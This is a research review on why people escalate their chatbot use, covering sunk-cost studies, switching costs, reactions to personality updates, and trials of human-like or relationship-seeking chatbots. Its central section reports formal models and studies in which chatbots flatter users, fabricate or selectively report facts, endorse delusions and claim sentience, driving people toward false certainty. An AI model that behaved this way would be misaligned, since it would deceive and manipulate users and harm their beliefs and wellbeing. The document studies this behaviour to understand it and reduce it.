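Learning about sunk costs may not do much to prevent the fallacy. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski question to 61 students in an economics class that had covered sunk costs earlier that term. About a third chose the more expensive trip, the same proportion as among psychology students who had never studied economics. A habit of checking one's first intuition may help more. *Sunk cost fallacy*, a reference entry on the website BehavioralEconomics.com, cites research by Ronayne and colleagues in which a capacity for such reflection reduced sunk cost behaviour.

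### Time and effort instead of money

Chatbot users mostly spend time, and it is less clear that time has the same effect as money. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that people choosing between hypothetical projects were influenced by money they had already spent, but hardly by time. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, repeated three of Soman's studies with 821 Americans. In the project study, they found an effect for both. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1, the effect was 0.32 for time and 0.23 for money, compared with 0.02 and 0.32 in the original. But in a study about theatre and concert tickets, time had less influence than money, as Soman had found.

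Petrov and colleagues also describe research on hypothetical unhappy relationships. People were more willing to stay if they had invested money, but not if they had invested time. An effect of time was easier to detect when researchers asked how much longer people would stay instead of whether they would stay. This is relevant to chatbots because users often decide whether to continue for another half hour but seldom whether to leave for good.

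The evidence that mental effort produces a sunk cost effect is even weaker. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an early finding of this effect, and that researchers still dispute whether it is reliable.

### Why past costs drop out, and when they seem not to

Suppose Ines has already spent S hours on the conversations. If she continues, she will get a future benefit B₁ at a future cost C₁. If she stops, she will get B₀ at a cost C₀ from whatever she does with her evenings instead. In total, continuing is worth B₁ − C₁ − S and stopping is worth B₀ − C₀ − S, so S cancels out when she compares them.

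Some behaviour that looks like honouring a sunk cost is nonetheless sensible, because the past is linked to something in the future:

- Past effort may have brought the goal closer. Someone who has waited twenty minutes for a bus that comes every half hour has a good reason to wait a little longer.
- Past effort may carry information. If Ines chose a project carefully in March, one bad week in October is weak evidence that she was wrong.
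- Other people may trust someone who finishes what they start, and a person who drops every plan at the first difficulty will finish very few.
- Regret is itself a future cost. If stopping would make Ines miserable for a month, she may count that month, although not the evenings that caused it.

A chatbot can make the first two reasons seem stronger than they are. If it keeps telling someone that a breakthrough is close, continuing looks worthwhile regardless of the time already spent. Advice to ignore sunk costs will not correct this mistake, because it is a false belief about the future.

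### Switching costs: a worked example

Suppose a rival chatbot would save Ines 2 hours a month, but she would need 6 hours to give it the same context about her. Over m months, switching would save her a net 2m − 6 hours.

Switching would lose her 2 hours if she needs a chatbot for only two more months, but save her 18 hours over a year. She breaks even at three months, so she should switch only if she expects to use a chatbot for longer than that. Whether she has already spent 10 hours or 500 with her current chatbot makes no difference to this calculation. She shows the sunk cost effect if she expects to use a chatbot for another year but stays with her current one because of the 500 hours.

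She could also stay too long without any sunk cost effect. If she reconsiders every month but looks only two months ahead, she will stay every time and lose the 18 hours. A tool that transferred her context in one hour would change her decision, because she would then gain 3 hours over those two months. People who stay only because of a switching cost should leave when it disappears, but someone held by sunk costs might not.

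Switching costs between chatbots can explain why someone uses one product instead of another, but not why they use it for four hours a night. Ines can close the window at eleven without having to rebuild her context in another chatbot. Sunk cost could explain escalation only if it also affected how long she talks.

### Endowment, self-made things and commitment

Other effects can also make people hold on to what they have. The endowment effect is the tendency to demand more for giving something up than one would have paid to get it, and it can occur even when the thing was a gift. People also tend to value things more when they made them themselves, which marketing researchers call the IKEA effect. Someone who has spent a weekend writing a character's backstory may like the character more than an identical one written by a stranger. Both effects make a person value the thing itself more highly,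 whereas a pure sunk cost effect can keep someone from giving up a thing they consider worthless.

In the psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model of close relationships, commitment rises with satisfaction and with the size of one's investments, and falls as the alternatives get better. This helps to explain why people stay in relationships that make them unhappy. Investments include the time and secrets that partners have shared, as well as the mutual friends and home they would lose by separating. Rusbult's "investment" therefore combines sunk costs with losses that leaving would cause, much as the investment step of Eyal's Hook model does.

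The model is easy to apply to companion chatbots. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) followed users over time and asked whether they deliberately shared personal things with their companion and whether it was irreplaceable to them. The first question resembles a measure of investment, and the second resembles a measure of lacking alternatives. But a user could answer yes to both simply because the companion is good company.

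### What chatbot users accumulate

The product stores some of what a user builds up. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes Replika users who customise their companion's appearance and voice, while the chatbot forms "memories" of their conversations and tends to pick up their slang, humour and typos. Other investments, such as fees paid and confessions made, cannot be undone. The table separates what a user cannot get back from what still depends on the decision to continue or stop.

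| What has built up | Sunk | Still at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The hours of conversation that produced it | The time needed to explain everything again elsewhere |
| A tuned character | The effort of shaping it | The character's company, or the effort of rebuilding it |
| Disclosures | The act of having told | Being understood without explanation; privacy, if the user can delete the records |
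| A shared project | The work done so far | The value of finishing it, minus the work that remains |
| Subscription fees | Past payments, including prepaid months without a refund | Future payments |

Only past fees are purely a sunk cost. The other four combine hours already spent with something that may still be useful, so a user who mentions them as a reason to stay is not necessarily making a mistake. How useful they are also varies. Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Human Bonds*, interviewed 12 Replika users and found that telling the chatbot about oneself deepened the relationship, while the chatbot's memory failures did little to hinder it. For those users, stored memory may have been less of a reason to stay than a product designer would expect.

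### Grief after a personality update

When a company changes a chatbot's personality overnight, researchers can see how users react to losing something they have built up. In February 2023 an update removed erotic role-play from Replika. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes research in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues treated these two updates as natural experiments. They analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, written in the 30 days before and after each update.

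Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, with users writing that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of posts about this kind of loss on the Replika forum, and 15% on the ChatGPT forum, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These are counts of words, not diagnoses, and De Freitas notes that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users. Some of the negative posts may have been ordinary complaints about a worse product.

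The updates changed the companion users could expect to talk to the next day, but not what they had already invested in it. Their grief is therefore primarily evidence that they had lost something they valued.

Attachment would explain why the loss hurt so much. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute lists four signs of attachment used in psychology: staying close to someone, feeling distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to cope with the rest of life. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four. The reaction to the updates fits distress at separation. It was stronger among users of Replika, an app meant for intimate relationships, but they may also have invested more, which could also explain the difference.

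To find a sunk cost effect, researchers would have to look at what people did after their chatbot changed. One example would be someone who kept paying for a Replika they no longer enjoyed because they had already paid for a year. The closest reports are of people trying to bring the old chatbot back. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post summarising an MIT Media Lab paper on five online communities, says that users who believed the loss was reversible could get stuck trying to restore the old personality. This resembles the company president who pays to finish the plane, but people would also do it if they missed the companion and thought they had a fair chance of getting it back. The same is true of the ChatGPT users in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), who set out to rebuild the model themselves, because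 they were making a new effort for the sake of future conversations.

### How to test for sunk cost in chatbot use

None of this research on chatbots varied what people had already invested while keeping their prospects the same. *Living with AI Companions* came closest to a test by measuring how much users disclosed about themselves and how they used the chatbot later. If disclosure worked as an investment that kept people using the chatbot, those who disclosed more at the start should have used it more intensively later, but the association was practically zero (−0.03). Heavier use at the start did predict more disclosure later (0.28), so people may confide in a chatbot because they use it a lot, not the other way round. This is only indirect evidence against sunk cost, because the study measured how much people were disclosing at the time, not everything they had put in over the months.

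Interviews also contain cases that would be unlikely if the sunk cost effect were strong. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), one participant went from asking for a cookie recipe to relying on several chatbots for emotional support. But another used a therapeutic chat every day for six months to analyse social situations, then stopped when they no longer needed it.

A direct test could copy the theatre experiment. Researchers would recruit people willing to pay $40 for two months of a chatbot and, once they had agreed, give a random half $30 back. Everyone would get the same chatbot. After two weeks, the researchers would offer everyone a slightly better one for free, with their history copied over so that switching would involve no loss or extra work. If people who had paid the full $40 turned down the better chatbot more often than those who got the refund, the most likely reason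 would be the money they had already spent.

The effect of invested time is harder to test, because hours spent with a chatbot also produce familiarity, affection and a better-tuned product. One solution would be to have everyone use the same chatbot for four hours. Half of the participants would spend nearly all of that time setting up a personal assistant, while the other half would spend twenty minutes on setup and the rest on ordinary questions. The researchers would then discard all the setups and give everyone an identical assistant, so that any remaining difference between the groups could not come from having a better or self-made product.

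To test for escalation, the researchers would also ask participants at the start how long they meant to talk each day, and then record how often they went over. If people who had spent more went over their limits more often, sunk cost would help explain why they talk for so long. If they were only more likely to turn down the better chatbot, sunk cost would explain their loyalty to a product but not how long they use it.

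## Formal models: how an agreeable chatbot makes a careful reasoner certain

People may also keep returning to a chatbot because the conversations make them surer of something. Ines began with a suspicion about her manager, and by September she treats it as a fact. The usual explanation is confirmation bias, but several mathematical models published in 2026 suggest that even someone who reasons without bias can become certain of something false if a chatbot fits its evidence to what they say.

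### Confirmation bias without a chatbot

Confirmation bias affects where people search for evidence, how closely they question it and what they later remember. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research in which people looking for information online often typed search terms that contained their belief, such as "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects". The search engine returned matching pages, and people did not notice the slant or correct for it.

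The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it is often sensible to test a belief by checking the cases in which one expects a "yes". This works well when the thing one is looking for is rare. Suppose that 2% of furniture deliveries arrive damaged and Ines suspects one packing firm. She will soon find out whether she is wrong if she inspects that firm's deliveries, whereas other firms' deliveries will mostly be intact whether she is right or not.

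Checking only the cases a belief covers works badly when the belief is too narrow. If Ines thinks a driver is late on Mondays and checks only Mondays, each late arrival will seem to prove her right, even if the driver is late every day. People make the same mistake in Peter Wason's number-guessing experiment of 1960. A chatbot's replies, unlike the driver's punctuality, can also depend on what the user believes.

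### One round of conversation

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a simple model of this situation. It concerns a single yes-or-no question. Their example is whether vaccines are safe, but it could equally be whether Ines's manager wants to push her out. Suppose the true answer is no, and Ines starts out undecided, at 50%. Each round then has four steps:

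1. Ines states an opinion. The model draws it at random from her current belief, so if she is 70% sure of her suspicion, she voices it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot obtains two relevant facts, such as an email that left her off the list or an invitation to a meeting. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the true answer and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion Ines has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
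4. Ines revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that any given reply is sycophantic. A sycophantic reply supports whatever view of the manager Ines has just voiced, because the chatbot has no opinion of its own and no plan to persuade her. If she voiced the opposite view in the next round, a sycophantic reply would support that instead.

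### Twelve messages to near-certainty

Chandra and colleagues first consider a naive user, who assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Such a user reasons perfectly from a false assumption. When a message supports her suspicion, she compares how likely it would be if the suspicion were true (3/5) with how likely it would be if the suspicion were false (2/5):

new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5

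Each confirming message multiplies Ines's odds by 1.5. She starts at 50% and is 60% sure after one message, 69% after two, 84% after four and 96% after eight. Twelve multiply her odds by 1.5¹², or about 130, which makes her more than 99% sure. A contrary message cancels a confirming one, so twenty confirming and eight contrary messages have the same effect as twelve confirming ones.

With an impartial chatbot, the chance that she ever receives twelve more messages for the false answer than for the true one is under 1%, because most of the facts point to the truth. With a chatbot that always flatters (π = 1), the facts no longer matter. Her first opinion is equally likely to be true or false, and the chatbot confirms it, which makes her more likely to repeat it. She ends up on the side she first voiced about three times in four. On average, she takes about 17 rounds to become 99% sure of an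 answer, and that answer is false half the time.

A chatbot that flatters only half the time can still lead Ines to a false belief. Once she is more than 60% sure of her suspicion, the next message is more likely to strengthen it than weaken it. Under the model's probabilities, about 31% of naive users of such a chatbot would eventually become 99% sure of the false answer.

### Simulations of four cases

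Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user at some point became at least 99% sure of the false answer, an outcome they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. They repeated the simulations with two possible remedies. In one, the chatbot could choose which fact to report but not invent any. In the other, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. The table compares each case with an impartial chatbot.

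| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that can fabricate | More spirals at every π from 0.1 upward, reaching 50% at π = 1 | More spirals for π between 0.1 and 0.5, with the rate falling from 0.6 |
| Strictly factual chatbot | Fewer spirals than with fabrication, but still more from π = 0.1 upward | More spirals from π = 0.2 upward |

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up random claims, to separate the effect of flattery from that of plain error. It caused some spirals among naive users, but significantly fewer than the flattering chatbot at every π above zero. Random errors do not depend on the user's opinion, so they tend to cancel out.

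The factual chatbot misleads by choosing which true facts to report. When Ines voices her false suspicion, each of the two facts has a 60% chance of contradicting it, so both do 36% of the time. In the other 64% of rounds, the chatbot has at least one true fact that supports her suspicion. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. If the factual chatbot always flatters, a naive user who is more than about 71% sure of the false answer will tend to grow surer. About 15% of naive users would eventually reach 99% without reading any false statements. Citing real sources can therefore reduce the danger, but cannot remove it if the chatbot selects those sources to please the user.

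### Why informed users do better

The informed user in the model knows exactly how the chatbot chooses a sycophantic reply, but not how often it gives one. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and revises her beliefs about the chatbot and about the question together. If she voices one opinion and then its opposite, and the chatbot supports both, she has reason to suspect flattery and give its replies less weight.

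On average this works. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, reran the simulation and found that informing users cut the share who became deluded at a high sycophancy rate from about 45% to almost zero. But an informed user who discovers that the chatbot nearly always flatters has no reliable source, so she doesn't learn the truth and her belief stays close to 50%.

She is still not immune, because the chatbot may be agreeing either to flatter her or because she is right. When π is moderate, some replies are informative, so she cannot ignore them all. In an unlucky conversation, she may become sure of the false answer before she has seen enough to recognise the flattery. The danger from a fabricating chatbot therefore falls at high values of π, when its constant agreement makes the flattery easier to recognise.

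A factual flatterer is harder to detect. When the user voices a false belief, a chatbot that always flatters and can fabricate will agree 100% of the time, but a factual one will agree only 64% of the time because it sometimes has no supporting fact to offer. That is closer to the 40% expected of an impartial chatbot, so the user needs a longer conversation to tell the factual flatterer from an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is why informed users were more vulnerable to the factual flatterer than to the fabricating one.

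The trade publication PPC Land points out that the paper's chart for informed users goes up only to 1.5%, compared with 60% for naive users. Probability theory leads us to expect such low rates, because someone who starts undecided and understands the source correctly has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all the values of π that she considered possible. In this model, awareness therefore removes most of the risk but not all of it. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a tiny rate would affect many people among a billion users.

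Real users may be less well protected, because knowing about flattery does not always lead people to discount it. The New York Times reported on the delusional spirals of Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept talking to them. Some people also like being flattered. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), about 10% of the discussions among ChatGPT users expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, while about 1% reported that it had damaged their trust.

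### When each side amplifies the other

Dohnány and colleagues state their theory in words instead of equations. Unlike this model, it assumes that the user is biased. She welcomes support for her worry and treats the chatbot's fluent, confident language as independent confirmation. Dohnány and colleagues compare the resulting loop to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and strengthen it in each other.

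The first model's numbers can help show how much a user's own bias would add. Suppose Ines gives contrary messages only half the weight of confirming ones. She would then be 99% sure after 48 messages, even if the source sent equal numbers of both. Dohnány and colleagues also note that people with psychosis tend to jump to conclusions from little evidence. Someone who tripled their odds after each confirming message, instead of multiplying them by 1.5, would pass 99% after only five messages.

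Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. In their simulated conversations, they instructed the chatbot to play one of six characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. This makes the amplification they found less surprising, and we can't tell from it how often an ordinary chatbot would behave the same way.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked at whether users and chatbots influence each other in real conversations. They took 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label those that endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. The user's messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's had a weaker but longer-lasting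 effect on the user.

The largest accumulated influence, however, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. The model of Chandra and colleagues leaves out this influence because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that has once endorsed a false belief may keep endorsing it even after the user begins to doubt it. Their evidence concerns only the order of events, so it cannot prove cause. And because everyone in the sample had already come to harm, it cannot show how often such loops begin.

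### How much depends on the assumptions

Chandra and colleagues chose their numbers arbitrarily, within a plausible range. They report that other values change how often spirals occur but not the overall pattern. For example, someone who starts out 90% sure of the truth would need 17 net confirming messages, instead of 12, to become 99% sure of the opposite.

The right value of π for real chatbots is less clear. Chandra and colleagues suggest 50–70%, based on tests of leading models by Fanous and colleagues in 2025. But Batista and Griffiths report that in only 14.7% of cases in the same tests, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objected. The lower figure may be a better guide to how often a chatbot gives up the truth to please someone. π has probably not fallen to zero since those tests, as *DelusionEval* (2026) found that current chatbots still behave in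 ways typical of delusional spirals.

A more serious limitation is that the model treats each message as independent evidence. Chatbots often repeat the same reassurance in different words. If twelve replies about Ines's manager all rest on the same three emails, a careful reasoner should count three pieces of evidence and be only 77% sure. A real user who reaches 99% may therefore be counting the same evidence more than once, a mistake the model's ideal user never makes.

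The model's users also have no other sources of information, and adding some would help less than one might expect. Suppose a naive user is already convinced of the false answer and her chatbot always flatters and can fabricate. She would need five ordinary impartial facts for every reply just to stop her confidence from growing, because two in five of those facts would point the wrong way. A single decisive fact would help far more. If Ines saw a letter in which her manager recommended her for promotion, it might outweigh all twelve messages, but only if she trusted it. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) describes how someone can come to trust a chatbot more than any outside source, or to find common knowledge irrelevant compared with the private understanding they have built with it.

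Two extensions of the model add other people as a source of evidence. In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti simulate a network of people who talk both to chatbots and to one another. A few well-connected people who learn the facts can pull the whole network away from a false belief. Konigsberg is less optimistic, having found in a simulation that an informed user who went on to talk to a friend distorted the friend's beliefs 85–95% as much as a naive user did. But Konigsberg measured distortion by comparison with a friend of someone who had used an impartial chatbot and so had probably learned the truth. An informed user who merely remains undecided passes on less of the truth, which also counts as distortion. The result is therefore better evidence that flattery deprives people of knowledge than that informed users spread delusions.

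The model also simplifies belief by reducing it to a yes-or-no question. Real beliefs change in content as well as in strength. For example, "my manager leaves me off emails" can become "the whole department is working against me". The model can describe growing confidence in either statement, but not the change from one to the other.

A different kind of model suggests that confidence may level off. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) multiply the strength of the chatbot's echo by the user's liking for flattery, then compare the product with the user's tendency to return to a balanced view. If this tendency sets the threshold at 1, an echo of 0.8 and a liking of 1 give a product of 0.8, and an unprejudiced user drifts back to being undecided. If the liking rises to 1.5, the product is 1.2, and the user's belief settles at about 74% on one side.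 With a product of 2, it settles at about 90%. Strong outside evidence can still reverse the belief. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their model to data from real users, so it remains unknown whether such a threshold exists and where it lies.

### From certainty to continued conversation

The model by Chandra and colleagues explains how a long conversation can produce certainty, but not why Ines stays up until one. Every simulated conversation lasts 100 rounds because the researchers set that length. The user cannot get bored, go to bed or decide that the matter is settled.

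To connect the two, a model would need a rule for when people stop. Suppose a user sends another message 95% of the time after a reply that agrees with her and 85% of the time after one that doesn't. Her conversations would last 20 messages on average with a chatbot that always agrees, and about 10 with an impartial one that agrees about half the time. She would reach a twelfth message in 57% of conversations with the first chatbot and 31% with the second. Agreement would then make each message more persuasive and also keep her there to read more of them.

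Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Paul Gallacher (2026) in which user satisfaction makes the chatbot more sycophantic, which speeds up the spiral. In practice, much of this adjustment happens when a company trains its next model on ratings from many users, so one user's approval may affect other people's conversations more than her own.

Growing certainty might instead end the conversation. If Ines only wants to know whether her manager is against her, she has no reason to keep asking once she feels sure, so her use should fall as her confidence rises. But her belief may also give her new tasks that the chatbot can help with, such as listing every slight, drafting a complaint or planning her delivery firm so that she can leave. In that case, her use should rise with her confidence.

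## Experiments on human-like chatbots

Ines says good night to her chatbot, which she would not do with a search engine. Several large trials have tested whether this kind of response matters by randomly assigning people to more or less human-like versions of a chatbot. Human-like design clearly changes how people feel about a chatbot, but few of the trials measured whether it makes people talk to it for longer.

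### Why people respond socially to machines

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots?* explains that early programs like this followed simple rules of grammar and substitution. In its best-known role, as a psychotherapist, ELIZA turned a statement such as "I am unhappy" into a question about being unhappy. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that someone can want privacy with a program even when they know what it is.

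In the 1990s Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it, an idea known as "computers are social actors". In one supporting experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings on that same computer than on a different one, as if they were being polite to it. But when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023, people were no longer polite to a desktop computer. She suggested that the theory may hold only for new technology. If so, the social appeal of chatbots might also fade as people get used to them.

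Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people are more likely to anthropomorphise something when it readily brings to mind what they know about humans, when they need to understand or predict its behaviour, and when they want company. A chatbot can meet all three conditions because it writes fluently, its replies are hard to predict, and it is available late at night. Epley and his colleagues also thought that people start from their knowledge of themselves and correct this first impression as they learn more about the object. This could explain why Ines feels rude closing the chat window even though she knows nobody is there.

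Evidence for the third condition is mixed. Epley and colleagues reported in 2008 that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets. In a 2016 replication, Jennifer Bartz and colleagues found that anxiety about close relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did.

### A companion chatbot against word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University, examined the role of social need. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play New York Times word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in satisfaction with their social lives. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three.

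The more people wanted company at the start, the more human-like they tended to find Replika later. The correlation was 0.40, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Someone can be lonely without wanting to talk to anyone, so wanting company may matter more than being lonely.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted company more reported that Replika had a bigger effect, good or bad, on their dealings with other people. They used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of this association anthropomorphism accounted for. A one-unit increase in wanting company went with an increase of 0.54 in anthropomorphism, and a one-unit increase in anthropomorphism went with an increase of 0.30 in reported social impact. Multiplying the two gives 0.16, a little over half of the total association of 0.29. The word games showed no such pattern, although some people attributed human qualities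 to those too.

The researchers did not randomise how much people wanted company or anthropomorphised the chatbot, so this result is weaker than the trial's random assignment might suggest. Participants rated the chatbot's human-likeness and its social impact in the same surveys, so those who enjoyed Replika may have rated both highly. Anthropomorphism also mediated an effect on people's relationships, not on their use of the chatbot.

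Fewer people carried on with Replika than with the word games after the trial, and only 6 of 65 were still chatting four weeks later. However, these participants had not sought out a companion, and people who download Replika because they want one might respond differently.

### Voice, text and topic

In the OpenAI and MIT Media Lab experiment, participants chose how long to talk to ChatGPT, and the researchers varied how human-like it was by changing its voice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the psychological results. The researchers assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, which made nine groups. The experiment lasted four weeks and produced more than 300,000 messages.

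Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. They detected no significant effect of voice or topic on any of these, even though the conversations differed between groups. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Those who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more socially attractive, tended to be more dependent on it.

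Because the researchers assigned the voices and topics at random, the lack of a difference is evidence that these features had little effect, at least over four weeks. The association with heavy use is weaker evidence of an effect, because participants chose how long to talk and lonelier people may have talked more. Guingrich and Graziano point out that the associations with time spent talking were small and that the experiment had no group without a chatbot.

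*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a French trial in which researchers asked half of 12,365 adults to have personal conversations with chatbots for 28 days, while the others went about their normal lives. The chatbot group ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and somewhat more depressed than the others. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person.

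This is good evidence that assigned conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier, so reverse causation may not fully explain the pattern Fang and colleagues found. But the comparison group had no daily task, and any solitary activity might have reduced the time participants spent with other people. Guingrich and Graziano gave their comparison group word games and found no difference in loneliness, though their trial was far smaller and could have missed a modest effect.

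If talking to a chatbot leaves people with less company, and wanting company makes the chatbot seem more human, the two effects could reinforce each other. This loop would help explain escalation, but so far it is only a hypothesis.

### Changing the dose

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have varied human-likeness more precisely. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a steering vector, a list of numbers (v) that they added to the internal activity of a language model as it processed text:

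steered activity = original activity + λ × v

When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. As λ rises, it becomes what Kirk and colleagues call relationship-seeking. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and shows an interest in the relationship. When λ is negative, it becomes cold and formal. Steering was much harder to override than written instructions to be warm, which a user can often override by asking the model to act more like a tool.

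In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British participants to one of five values of λ, from −1 to 1, and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, another 1,506 people had only one session.

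Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction separates wanting from liking, and the trial measured something close to both. After each conversation, people rated how engaging and likeable the model was, as a measure of liking. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the cold ones. People found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

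A company that compares two versions of a chatbot in a single conversation would see the 11-point gap but not its decline. Developers often train models on such short-term ratings, which Kirk and colleagues suggest may be one reason models have become more relationship-seeking. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

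Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly with a weekly question about whether people felt sad that their conversations were over. Sadness was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month with every version, but faster with the warmer ones. Meanwhile, people increasingly felt the model did not understand them. On average, they became sadder about stopping while finding the warm versions less engaging.

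This fits the idea that wanting can grow while liking falls, but sadness at parting is an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so they may have been reacting to the goodbye rather than feeling a stronger urge to talk. Such sadness is also closer to attachment than to the craving that makes someone open an app.

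Kirk and colleagues also found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of individual participants, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, about one additional person showed this pattern. When they compared emotional conversations with a warm model to policy debates with a cold one, the figure was one in every 11. These figures may overstate the danger because the main analysis counted only the direction of each change, so the 23% would include someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly.

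In a behavioural test at the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the model and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% of participants in the longer trial chose to do it. The odds were about half as high in the single-session trial, which implies a rate of about 28%. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two trials, so longer exposure may not explain the whole difference. In the longer trial, relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones on average, although a moderately warm version got the most.

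### Why more human-like is not always more appealing

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, engagement ratings, attachment and the desire for future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5 and were lower for the most relationship-seeking version, at a λ of 1. Its excessive emotion, or its stories about a life it had never had, may have put people off. The typical model released in 2025 had a warmth equivalent to a λ of about 0.28, so making it somewhat warmer could still have increased attachment.

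The topic of conversation sometimes mattered more than how human the model seemed. Emotional conversations raised reliance on the model by nearly 9 points compared with policy debates, while relationship-seeking raised it by less than 3. The gap between emotional and policy conversations also widened over the month. This agrees with Suh and colleagues' survey, in which emotional use helped explain later problems. Ines may therefore have come to rely more on her chatbot when she went from discussing spreadsheets to discussing her manager, even if its personality stayed the same.

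Memory had surprisingly little effect. People could easily tell whether the model remembered them, and those whose version did saw it as slightly more like a friend, but they did not find it more engaging or likeable. This is some evidence against the idea that people keep talking to a chatbot mainly because of what it has stored about them, although four weeks of short conversations produce much less history than Ines has built up.

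After a month with a relationship-seeking version, participants were also more inclined to believe that AI systems are actually conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single session had no such effect. Chatbots sometimes claim to be sentient in real conversations too, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that longer exchanges tended to follow these claims.

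These effects may not all come from human-likeness, because the steering that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. People may therefore have become attached partly because the warm versions agreed with them.

### Human-like cues, trust and intelligence

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) varied more ordinary features of a chatbot in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They first asked 1,100 people in ten countries to chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim to be human. Even so, 68% rated it at least somewhat human-like, and 75% gave it a high rating for being conscious.

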